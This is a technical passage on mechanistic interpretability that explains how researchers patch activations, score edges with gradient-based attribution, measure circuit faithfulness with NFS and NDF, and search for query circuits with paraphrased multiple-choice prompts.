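A probe can show that a vector contains some information in an easily readable form, but not that later components use it, so Wong and colleagues also patched the vectors. For each question, they made corrupted prompts by swapping either the letters or the texts of the correct option and another option, which changed the correct letter, for example from A to B. They then replaced the vectors at the line breaks after these two options with those from the original prompt.

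They could match the options in two ways. If "white" was option A in the original and is now option B, its original value can go to the option that now reads "white" or to the option that is now labelled A. In some runs they replaced the whole vector, and in others only its component along the direction that the probe had learned. The scores give the share of the original letter's lost logit that each patch restored:

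| Swapped in the corrupted prompt | Options matched by | Llama, probe direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | Text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The probe direction had a substantial effect only when the options were matched by letter, and Wong and colleagues infer that this signal is coupled to the letter. But a simpler signal, one that marks an option as correct with no link to its letter, would produce the same result. "White" is the right answer in both prompts, so matching by text gives it roughly the value it already had, and little should change. Matching by letter marks option A as right and option B as wrong, so the answer moves to A. Under either explanation, the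 result is good evidence that the models use the signal and that Llama depends on it more than Qwen does.

The whole vectors contain more than this mark. When the letters were swapped, copying the vector for "white" from the original prompt fully restored the answer A in Llama, although "white" was now labeled B. The option's text and position were the same in both prompts, so the vector at the line break probably also holds the option's letter. Some of the binding may therefore happen early, even though the probe can't detect the winning letter at the end of the list.

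Wong and colleagues also patched the directions that the four-way probe used to identify the winner. This had a large effect at the final bracket, but almost none at "Answer" or at the line break after the last option. When they had swapped only the letters, the winning text was in the same place in both prompts, so the patch at the line break had no new position to transfer and we can learn little from its failure. But the patch there also failed when they had swapped the texts, which did change the position. So the early record of the winner doesn't control the answer by itself. The later heads may instead read the marks at the individual options, or other copies of the information may outweigh a change in one place.

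In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found similar marks in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a single question about the year the Second World War ended. When they suppressed the mark on the correct option and added it to another, the model's answer changed. They couldn't work out in any depth how the model computes the marks.

Marks on the options can't be the only mechanism, though. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the options come before the question, the model can't yet tell which of them is correct when it processes them. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 92% of ARC-Easy questions correctly in this order, compared with 99% in the usual one. In each of three tests with different Llama models, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to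 the answer in both orders. The models may still choose differently in each order, because heads at the end of the computation could receive the choice from different sources. An explanation of how a model answers one prompt may therefore fail if someone rearranges the prompt.

### Position and label bias

A model can also favour an option for reasons unrelated to its content. Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as the last option. Label bias is a preference for a letter, perhaps because "A" is a more common token than "D". The usual test moves the correct answer through all four places and compares the scores. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this can't separate the two biases, because the letter changes along with the place. Shuffling the letters would help separate them, but Wong and colleagues didn't use their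 shuffled prompts to measure bias.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the usual test on MMLU. The figures are the gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy with the correct answer in its best and worst places:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
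| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Query circuits are most vulnerable to this problem because Wu and Barez mostly study a model with about a billion parameters that has to answer directly with a letter.

*Anchored Answers* (2024) traced GPT-2's preference for "A" to some of its attention heads and to vectors stored in its MLP blocks. Lieberum and colleagues found "single letter" heads in Chinchilla that mostly attend to one fixed label, whichever option is correct. A component that always makes A more likely will help whenever A is correct, so it could be included in the sarcoidosis circuit without having played any part in choosing necrosis. The internal causes of option-order effects in general remain an open question, which *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) leaves to future research.

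Hints in the prompt can also redirect the heads that select the letter. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied questions that models answered correctly until the prompt included a cue such as "I think the answer is B." In three models, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their outputs from the prompt without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, while doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found "decision heads" in four model families. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and after a persuasive passage they attend to the wrong one. Finding such a head in a circuit explains how the letter reached the output, but not whether the evidence or a hint led the head to attend to that option.

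### What the circuit for such a question should contain

A good query circuit for the sarcoidosis question should include the routes by which the patient's details affect the model's assessment of each option. It should also include the routes that carry the result to the final bracket and turn it into a letter, and any components that favour A regardless of the case. A circuit with only the heads that retrieve the letter would leave out the medical assessment.

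Relabelling the options would help distinguish these parts. If necrosis stays first in the list but its label changes from A to C, the routes that assess the options should work as before, and the later routes should now produce C. Components with a fixed preference for A should still favour A, which would now be the wrong answer.

Wu and Barez's graph doesn't distinguish between token positions, so a head would appear as one node even if it helped both to assess an option at that option's line break and to fetch the letter at the final bracket. Separating these two roles requires patching the head at each position in turn.

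## Scoring the connections that matter for one prompt

To find a query circuit, Wu and Barez run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, score each edge by how much the answer depends on it, and keep the highest-scoring edges, up to the maximum number the circuit may contain (the edge budget). Researchers developed this procedure for capability circuits, where they can average the scores over many prompts. It works much less well on a single prompt.

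### The indirect effect

An edge's score is its indirect effect, which is how much the answer changes when that edge alone carries its value from the corrupted prompt:

*a*(*e*) = *L*(*M*(*q* | *e* ← *e*′)) − *L*(*M*(*q*))

Here *q* is the original prompt, *M*(*q*) is the model's output on it, and *L* scores that output, usually by the logit difference. The edge carries the vector *e* on the original prompt and *e*′ on the corrupted one. The arrow means the researcher replaces *e* with *e*′ while the rest of the model processes the original prompt. If the logit difference is 3.0 in the ordinary run and 2.2 with one edge corrupted, that edge has an indirect effect of −0.8. For a capability circuit, researchers average this number over a dataset.

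The direct way to get these scores is to corrupt each edge in turn and measure how much the answer changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which automates this. It works backwards from the output and leaves an edge corrupted if the answer barely changes. But Wu and Barez count two runs of the model per edge, which would mean more than 770,000 runs for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In their timing test on GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about 5 hours to find the circuit for one IOI prompt, while gradient-based methods took less than 10 seconds.

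### Estimating every edge at once

A gradient measures how quickly the answer's score changes when the numbers in a vector change slightly. A single backward pass, which developers also use in training, gives the gradient at the input of every node. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the gradient at its receiving end by the difference between its values in the two runs. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

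EAP assumes that the slope is constant between the original value and the corrupted one, which is often wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that EAP's scores correlate only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and are about twice as large.

EAP can also miss an important edge because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, the slope may be flat at the original prompt even though a larger change would matter. For example, if a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one token, slightly changing its query does almost nothing, but replacing the query could redirect its attention completely. In their test of whether GPT-2 Small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until the budget reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP underrated the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block.

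Their solution, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts:

*a*(*e*) ≈ (*e* − *e*′) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ₑ*L*(*M*(*z*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*z* − *z*′)))

The token embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts are *z* and *z*′, and *m* is the number of blends. The symbol Σₖ means adding up the results for *k* = 1 to *m*, and ∇ₑ is the gradient with respect to the vector that the edge delivers. The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. With *m* = 5, the first blend is one-fifth original and four-fifths corrupted, and the last is the original prompt itself. With *m* = 1, only the original prompt is left and the formula reduces to EAP. (The subtraction runs in the opposite direction from the first formula, so edges that support the answer now have positive scores.)

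Hanna and colleagues used five blends and found that three were nearly as good, while Wu and Barez used 20. The reason for EAP-IG's success isn't obvious. It does better than EAP on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. But it doesn't consistently estimate the exact effects with less error, and its ranking of all edges agrees less well with the exact ranking than EAP's does.

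Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG can still rank two edges in the wrong order. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average slope, as though the value changed at a constant rate from blend to blend. If most of the change happens where the slope is steep, the score is too low. They instead multiply each slope by the change in value at that step. They prove that this ranks edges correctly when the edges' effects add up, although effects inside a real model often don't. EAP-IG doesn't guarantee a correct ranking even when they do.

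### Filling the budget

The simplest way to build a circuit from the scores is greedy selection, which takes the highest-scoring edges until the budget runs out. Nothing in the resulting circuit may feed some of these edges or receive their output. Hanna and colleagues instead build backwards from the logits, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This ensures that the circuit uses every edge's output, but some edges may still have nothing feeding them.

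They found that building a circuit backwards gave more faithful circuits than taking the top edges, which is called greedy selection. Wu and Barez found little difference between the two on three tasks, so they chose greedy selection because it was much faster. For a circuit of 100,000 edges in the Llama model, it took less than 0.1 seconds, while building backwards took 275 seconds.

Hanna and colleagues also rank edges by the absolute value of their scores. Choosing only edges that support the answer would produce a circuit that performs better, but it would leave out components like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. These are part of how the model behaves, even though they make the right name less likely.

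### The corrupted prompt decides which edges can score

If an edge carries the same vector in both runs, *e* − *e*′ is zero and so is its score. *MIB* includes several ways to corrupt a simple question, "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four colours labelled A to D:

| What changes | Does the correct label change? | Edges that can score highly |
|---|---|---|
| The labels become 1 to 4, or random letters | Yes | Those that match an option to its label |
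| The correct option moves to another place | Yes | Those that keep track of where it is |
| "Brown" in the statement becomes another colour | Yes | Those that compare the statement with the options |
| "Box" becomes another object | No | Those that carry the object's name |

Wu and Barez want to find the edges that connect the question to the options. The third change would reveal these edges, but an exam question rarely has one word that a researcher can swap to get a different answer. They instead replace the question with a generic one, "Which is the most possible answer?", which works for any multiple-choice question.

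This contrast removes several details at once. In the sarcoidosis example, it removes the patient's age and sex along with the diagnosis and the pain. An edge that carries only the age could therefore score well if the age helps the model choose an option. To find out whether the diagnosis itself mattered, one would need a second corrupted prompt that changes only the disease.

The shortened prompt also doesn't always leave the model undecided. On one marketing question, the model gave the correct option a probability 0.96 higher than the average wrong option. With the question removed, the gap was still 0.53, and Wu and Barez mention position bias as a possible cause. A component that favours option A equally in both runs gets a score of zero and stays out of the circuit, so the circuit can explain only what the question added. The component still pushes the answer towards A when researchers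 test the circuit, because edges outside the circuit carry their values from the corrupted run.

Blending two prompts also requires them to have the same number of tokens. This is easy in the IOI task, where one name replaces another, but a long case history and a six-word question differ in length, so researchers have to pad the shorter prompt or align the two in some other way.

### Why the scores fail on one prompt

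Wu and Barez first tried EAP-IG on IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, with a budget of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total. On average, the query circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on their own prompts, while a capability circuit of the same size recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because overshooting on some prompts can offset falling short on others when performance is totaled over the dataset. Still, one would expect a circuit made for a single prompt to have an advantage on it.

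The results were worse on exam questions. On the astronomy questions in MMLU, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of those in the Llama model, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. A search using paraphrases later found much smaller circuits that worked, so this result doesn't show that the answers depend on that much of the model. Increasing the number of blends from 20 to as many as 1,000 didn't help, so the problem isn't that the average is too coarse.

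Wu and Barez give two explanations. The first is gradient noise. An edge that carries irrelevant information can still have a nonzero gradient on a particular prompt, and so receive a high score by accident. Averaging scores over many prompts reduces these errors, by a factor of about 32 for 1,000 prompts if the errors are independent. With a single prompt, there is nothing to average. The number of edges makes the problem worse. If 1% of the Llama model's edges had misleadingly high scores, those 3,867 edges could fill most of a 5,000-edge budget.

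Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores vary from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 Small. The exact effect of an edge typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, and with EAP the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. All of this variation is a nuisance for a capability circuit, but the variation in exact effects is part of what a researcher wants to explain with a query circuit, since an edge may really matter more on one prompt than on another. The additional variation from EAP is error, and a researcher with only one prompt can't separate it from the real variation.

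*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition based on *MIB*. This fits the idea that noise is a large part of the problem. But identifying unstable contributions requires more than one set of scores.

The other explanation is that the combined effect of several edges isn't the sum of their individual effects. Suppose two heads carry the same clue to a later component, which adds 4 to the logit difference if it receives the clue from at least one of them. Corrupting either edge alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the clue, so each has an indirect effect of zero. Corrupting both removes the 4 points. A circuit built from the exact scores would leave out both edges in favour of any edge with even a tiny effect, and would no longer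 produce the answer. Plain EAP also scores both edges zero, because the slope is zero when both heads supply the clue.

EAP-IG does better here, because blending the prompts weakens both heads at once. Suppose each head's signal grows steadily from 0 to 1 as the blend moves towards the original prompt, and the later component adds 4 times the combined signal, up to a maximum of 4. The slope is then 4 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so each edge gets a score of 2. But now suppose that the component needs both heads, and adds 4 times the product of their signals. The slope for each edge rises steadily from 0 to 4, which again averages 2:

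| | One head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference on the original prompt | 4 | 4 |
| With one edge corrupted | 4 | 0 |
| With both edges corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Exact indirect effect of each edge | 0 | −4 |
| EAP-IG score of each edge, with many blends | 2 | 2 |

EAP-IG gives the same scores in both cases, but the right circuits are different. If one head is enough, a circuit with a single edge gives the full 4 points, and the second edge wastes part of the budget. If both heads are needed, a single edge gives nothing. Even accurate scores for individual edges can't fully describe which combinations work. Testing combinations directly isn't feasible either, since the Llama model has about 75 billion pairs of edges, not counting larger groups. Wu and Barez leave this problem unsolved.

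Their experiments don't establish how much each explanation contributes. Exact patching would remove the gradient noise and leave only the interactions, but they ruled it out as too slow. *MIB* offers some evidence from averaged circuits for the IOI task. It measures the distance between circuit and model over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is best. In GPT-2 Small, exact patching scored 0.02 and EAP-IG 0.03, but in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49 and EAP-IG 0.02. The comparison is imperfect because exact patching used fewer prompts, but it suggests that exact scores for individual edges wouldn't solve the problem on their own.

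### Where in the prompt an edge matters

All these scores also pool the token positions. The usual method calculates a score at each position and adds them up, as the formulas in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) show. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can distort the ranking. If an edge supports the answer at one position and opposes it at another, its scores can cancel out. An edge with a small effect at every position can also rank above an edge with a large effect at the only position that matters.

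They measured both problems on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Adding up the absolute values of the scores, so that none could cancel, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Replacing that sum with each edge's largest score changed 17.5%. Using different samples of prompts changed less than 4%.

The method scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which the pooled graph lacks. To score one of these, it calculates how much a head's output would change if the key or value from one earlier token came from the corrupted run, then multiplies that change by the gradient. On the task of completing a war's end year, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than pooled circuits that were about as faithful. Some of this reduction is expected, because a pooled circuit that needs an edge at one position has to include it at every position.

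Haklay and colleagues must divide each prompt into matching parts, such as the event and the start year, to average over prompts of different lengths. A query circuit doesn't need this step because it explains only one prompt. But it needs a corrupted prompt that matches the original position by position, and a replaced exam question doesn't. With a closer match, such as a case history in which only the disease changes, the method could separate a head's role in judging the options from its role in producing the answer letter.

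## Measuring how much of an answer a circuit reproduces

Once the edge budget is full, researchers run the circuit with all other edges corrupted and compare the result with the full model's answer. Faithfulness is how closely the two match. The usual measure for capability circuits is the Normalized Faithfulness Score (NFS). Wu and Barez argue that NFS is unreliable for single exam questions and propose Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF) instead.

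### The older score

NFS combines three numbers: the model's score on the original prompt, *L*(*M*(*q*)), its score on the corrupted prompt, *L*(*M*(*q*′)), and the circuit's score on the original prompt, *L*(*C*(*q*)).

NFS = [*L*(*C*(*q*)) − *L*(*M*(*q*′))] / [*L*(*M*(*q*)) − *L*(*M*(*q*′))]

The denominator is how much the decisive clue changes the full model's logit difference, and the numerator is how much it changes the circuit's. If the model's logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 3 has an NFS of (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.67. An NFS of 1 means that the circuit's score equals the model's on the original prompt, and 0 means that it equals the model's on the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges and an NFS of at least 0.85.

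NFS can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the answer's score, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It is negative if the clue moves the circuit's score in the opposite direction from the model's.

Averages can hide both problems. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) calculated how much of the model's logit difference the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues reproduces on each prompt. On some prompts, the figure was tens of thousands of percent. Averaging these percentages gave a substantially higher result than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, as Wang and colleagues had done. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

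Wu and Barez found that NFS mostly stayed between 0 and 1 for query circuits on IOI. On the MMLU astronomy questions, NFS fluctuated widely as the circuits grew, even when averaged over all 152 questions.

### A score between 0 and 1

NDF measures how far the circuit's score is from the model's, relative to the same denominator, and treats any deviation above 1 as 1:

NDF = 1 − min( |[*L*(*M*(*q*)) − *L*(*C*(*q*))] / [*L*(*M*(*q*)) − *L*(*M*(*q*′))]| , 1 )

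The fraction is simply 1 − NFS. Subtracting NFS from 1 puts *L*(*M*(*q*)) − *L*(*M*(*q*′)) − *L*(*C*(*q*)) + *L*(*M*(*q*′)) over the denominator, and the two corrupted scores cancel. Therefore:

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − NFS|, 1)

NDF equals NFS when NFS is between 0 and 1. As NFS rises from 1 to 2, NDF falls from 1 to 0, so overshooting by 30% gives the same NDF as falling short by 30%. For any other value of NFS, NDF is 0.

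Wu and Barez derived NDF from the circuit-model distance (CMD) in *MIB*, which grades methods for finding circuits. The method has to produce a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them. CMD is the area between their NFS curve and the ideal value of 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − NFS(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

Here *C*ₖ is the circuit that contains a fraction *k* of the edges, and a perfect method would have a CMD of 0. NDF takes the gap at a single circuit size, caps it at 1 and subtracts it from 1, so higher is better. NDF is more useful than CMD for small circuits, because circuits with up to 1.3% of the edges make up only 1.3% of the range that CMD covers. That range also includes circuits that contain nearly all the edges, which helps explain why randomly chosen edges get a CMD of about 0.7 rather than 1.

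*MIB* also measures the area under the NFS curve itself, which rewards circuits for outperforming the model. *MIB* recommends this area for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. NDF follows CMD, which makes sense for explaining an answer, because a circuit that gets a question right when the model gets it wrong hasn't explained the model's answer.

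NDF has two drawbacks. First, it can penalize a method for correctly finding components that oppose the answer. For example, a small circuit's score can fall if it includes a negative name mover but has no room for the heads that normally outweigh it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises the same objection to CMD. Second, NDF's cap loses information, since an NFS of −0.1 and an NFS of −10 both become 0. *MIB* leaves its measures unbounded to avoid this loss.

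### Three marketing questions

Wu and Barez illustrate the two measures with three MMLU marketing questions. For these examples, they calculate scores by subtracting the average probability of the wrong options from the probability of the correct one. Their main experiments use logits instead of probabilities.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the circuit | 5,000 | 250,000 | 5,000 |
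| Model, original prompt | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Model, corrupted prompt | −0.16 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Circuit, original prompt | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| NFS | 2.15 | 1.32 | −1.57 |
| NDF | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

(The inputs are rounded, so recomputing the scores gives slightly different values, such as 2.17 for the first NFS.)

These circuits have an average NFS of 0.63, but the average is that high only because the overshoot on Question 1 offsets the failure on Question 3. Their average NDF of 0.23 is a fairer summary.

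But the two zeros come from misses of very different sizes. On Question 3, the model gives the right option almost all of the probability, while the circuit scores it below the average wrong option. The circuit misses the model's score by 1.09, a clear failure. On Question 1, the circuit misses by only 0.14, but the question changed the model's score by just 0.12, so the miss is larger than the change and the NDF is also zero. The circuit for Question 2 misses by 0.08, which would have given an NDF of about 0.33 on Question 1 and 0.81 on Question 3.

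Wu and colleagues, who proposed the correction to EAP-IG's scores, studied how |1 − NFS| behaves on single prompts. On one sentence that tested verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, it was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges, then rose to around 80 as they added more edges. NDF would have dropped from 0.73 to 0. Such extreme values usually occurred on prompts where the corruption barely changed the model's score. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts, so the extreme values didn't mean that the circuits were far from matching the model.

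They conclude that comparing these scores across prompts doesn't show which prompt has the better circuit. For a whole dataset, they prefer to divide the circuit's total effect by the model's total effect, which penalizes the circuit less for errors on prompts where the effect is small. NDF limits how far one prompt can pull down the average, since no prompt can score below 0, but every prompt still counts equally.

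Question 2 has a different problem. The model scores 0.39 when given only the options and 0.17 when given the question as well, so there is no gain for a circuit to recover. Adding the question lowered the model's score by 0.22 and the circuit's by 0.30. The circuit reproduces, with some exaggeration, how the question made the model less confident in the right option. A circuit with an NFS of 0 would have scored 0.39, higher than the model itself.

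One might well want to know why a question misled a model, but this is a different explanation from how the model found the answer, and an NDF of 0.68 doesn't reveal which of the two a circuit offers. One would have to report the three underlying scores as well. (This particular circuit wouldn't explain much either way, since it contains about 65% of the model's edges.)

### What an average NDF of 0.6 means

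Wu and Barez's figure of about 60% for circuits with 1.3% of the edges is an average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU questions. For each circuit, they chose the candidate with the highest NDF out of ten. An NDF of 0.6 means that the gap between the circuit's score and the model's averages 40% of the difference that the question makes, with any gap above 100% counted as 100%.

Different results could produce this average. Every circuit could have an NDF of 0.6, or 60% of them could have a perfect score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. Some circuits could also fall short while others overshoot.

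It also doesn't mean that the circuits answer 60% of the questions correctly or give the model's answer 60% of the time. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 with the question and −4 without it. A circuit with an NDF of 0.6 could have a logit difference of −1, which puts the right option below the average wrong one, although the model puts it above. Even a circuit with an NDF of 1 could choose a different letter from the model, because the logit difference combines the three wrong options.

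Measuring directly how often a circuit chooses the same answer as the model can reveal disagreements that average faithfulness misses. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, separately for prompts that the model gets right and wrong. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues had an average faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 Small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. GPT-2 Small rarely makes mistakes on this task, so the prompts it gets wrong hardly affect the average.

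Errors are much more common on exam questions. For Gemma-2 2B on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, a capability circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of this gap arises because a model's preference for its answer tends to be weaker when the answer is wrong, so a small deviation can change it. Several of the gaps on ARC shrank when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. These circuits were for whole tasks, but the same check would work for query circuits, and the share of matching letters would be useful to report beside the average NDF.

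The 0.6 should also be compared with the score of randomly chosen circuits, which get an average NDF of about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and ARC. Wu and Barez explain that the model distributes its logits over the option letters on both the original and the corrupted prompt, so even a poor circuit will sometimes land closer to the model's score than the corrupted prompt does. If random circuits get 0.15, then 0.6 is a little over halfway from chance to a perfect match.

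Wu and Barez also tested the complement of each circuit, which is all the edges the circuit leaves out. These complements scored about as low as random circuits, and they take this as evidence that the query circuits contain the critical edges. This evidence is weak, because the complements scored equally badly whichever method had chosen the circuit, including methods that produced poor circuits.

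The score also depends on what the edges outside the circuit carry. Zhang and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.956 for the same IOI circuit when they replaced everything else with averages, and 0.644 when they used values from another prompt. So the 0.6 on MMLU applies only to the contrast between the full question and its generic replacement.

### Does a higher NDF mean a better circuit?

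NDF would be more convincing if circuits with high scores were also more useful for something the score doesn't measure. Wu and Barez tested this with prompts like "The doctor said that", which GPT-2 Small tends to continue with "he". They started with 986 such prompts and kept the 50 on which the stereotypical pronoun's probability was more than 0.5 higher than the other pronoun's. They found ten circuits for each prompt, one from the prompt itself and nine from paraphrases, and then kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

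For each of these prompts, they used sparse autoencoders (networks that break a component's output into more readable features) to find gender-related features in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF. They then set those features to zero and measured how much the model's bias fell:

| | Circuit with the highest NDF | Circuit with the lowest NDF |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability gap | 0.063 | 0.011 |
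| Fall in the logit difference | 0.810 | 0.234 |
| Fall in the logit difference per feature | 0.073 | 0.014 |

The difference between the circuits is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The best circuits also did better per feature, so their advantage doesn't come only from containing more gender features.

The effect on the model is much smaller. The probability gap started at 0.542, so removing the best circuit's features eliminated about 12% of it, compared with 2% for the worst circuit's. The model still strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun. Probabilities understate the change somewhat, because one pronoun is already far ahead. In a related test, the logit difference for prompts with high-NDF circuits started at 3.435 and fell by 0.912. This cuts the odds in favour of the stereotypical pronoun from about 31 to 1 to about 12 to 1. These features still leave most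 of the bias unexplained.

That related test used all 50 prompts, with one circuit for each. The bias fell by 0.066 in probability for the 27 circuits with an NDF above 0.8, and by 0.038 for the other 23. This difference is smaller than the one between the best and worst of ten. It is also harder to interpret, because the high-NDF prompts started with a somewhat larger logit difference (3.435 against 3.090), and Wu and Barez note that faithful circuits are easier to find where the model is more confident.

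Together, the tests are reasonable evidence that, on short, formulaic sentences, circuits with a very high NDF are better than circuits with a low one. They don't establish that a circuit with an NDF of 0.7 is better than one with 0.6, or that the score works equally well on exam questions. Other research has found cases where faithfulness scores rank circuits wrongly. The outcome also isn't fully independent of the score, because both depend on the difference between "he" and "she", and a circuit that reproduces this difference should contain features that affect it.

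A fall in bias also doesn't show that the removed features represent stereotypes. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared circuits for stereotyped gender ("the nurse" and "she") with circuits for factual gender ("the sister" and "she") in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 7B. The circuits overlapped heavily, and each kind could perform much of the other's task. Removing the neurons most relevant to the bias also made the models much worse at predicting factual gender. In Wu and Barez's test, the corrupted version of "The doctor said that" is "The woman said that", so their circuits probably also mix the two. The features they removed may represent gender in general, in which case removing them would also make the model worse at choosing "she" for a woman.

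## Searching for a circuit with paraphrases of the prompt

A circuit built from a prompt's own edge scores often fails to reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, but Wu and Barez noticed that scores from a similar prompt sometimes give a better circuit. In one indirect object identification (IOI) example with GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring edges for the original sentence formed an unfaithful circuit, while those for some other IOI sentences formed small circuits that were faithful on the original sentence.

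Wu and Barez think the scores separate important edges from trivial ones only roughly. Similar prompts give similar scores, but small differences change which edges fit into the budget, and only some of the resulting combinations work. They compare the circuits to lottery tickets, where it makes sense to buy several if a single one is unlikely to win.

### Best-of-N sampling

Their method is called Best-of-N (BoN) sampling. For an exam question and a budget of 5,000 edges, it works like this:

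1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on the original prompt and on each paraphrase, which gives ten sets of scores.
3. Build a circuit from the 5,000 highest-scoring edges in each set.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original prompt, with every other edge corrupted, and calculate their Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), the score between 0 and 1.
5. Keep the circuit with the highest NDF.

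Researchers use the paraphrases only to get scores. A circuit is a list of edges between components, so they can find it with one prompt and run it on another. The winning circuit explains how the model answers the original prompt, even if they found it with a paraphrase.

"Paraphrase" means something different in each dataset:

| Dataset | Example | What Wu and Barez use as paraphrases | Is the right answer the same? |
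|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and ARC-Challenge | "What is true for a type-Ia supernova?" and four options | Rewordings of the question by GPT-4o, with the same options | Yes |
| Addition and multiplication | 41+260+303+48+87= | The same numbers in a different order | Yes |
| IOI | An unfinished sentence in which Amy and Laura get a snack and Laura gives it away | Nine other sentences from the dataset, with other names | Usually not |

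Only the exam questions have paraphrases in the ordinary sense. The arithmetic questions contain two to five numbers, and their paraphrases put the numbers in a different order. A quarter of these questions contain only two numbers, which have one other order, so BoN has at most two circuits to choose from.

### Building circuits of other sizes

BoN can reuse its ten sets of scores for any edge budget, but it has to test ten new circuits for each budget. Wu and Barez propose two shortcuts, interpolated Best-of-N (iBoN) and BoN with a constraint-adaptive score matrix (BoN-CSM). Both combine circuits that BoN has already found, and neither runs the model again.

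Suppose BoN has found the best circuits with two, four and six edges, and a researcher wants one with five:

| Size | Edges in the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b |
| 4 | a, c, d, e |
| 6 | a, c, d, f, g, h |

(The larger circuits don't contain every edge of the smaller ones, because each can come from a different paraphrase.)

iBoN starts with the largest circuit below the target size, which is a, c, d, e. It fills the remaining place with the highest-scoring new edge from the next larger circuit. If f scores higher than g and h, the result is a, c, d, e, f.

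BoN-CSM uses all the circuits at once. It ranks each edge by the smallest circuit that contains it, so a and b come first, then c, d and e, and then f, g and h. Within each group, edges with higher scores come first. The top five edges are a, b, c, d and e, which include b, an edge the four-edge circuit had dropped, and leave out f.

In the MMLU experiments, iBoN built a circuit of 3,500 edges by adding 1,500 edges from the 5,000-edge circuit to the 2,000-edge one. Both shortcuts gave circuits that were less faithful than BoN's but clearly more faithful than those built from a single prompt's scores.

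### How small the circuits are

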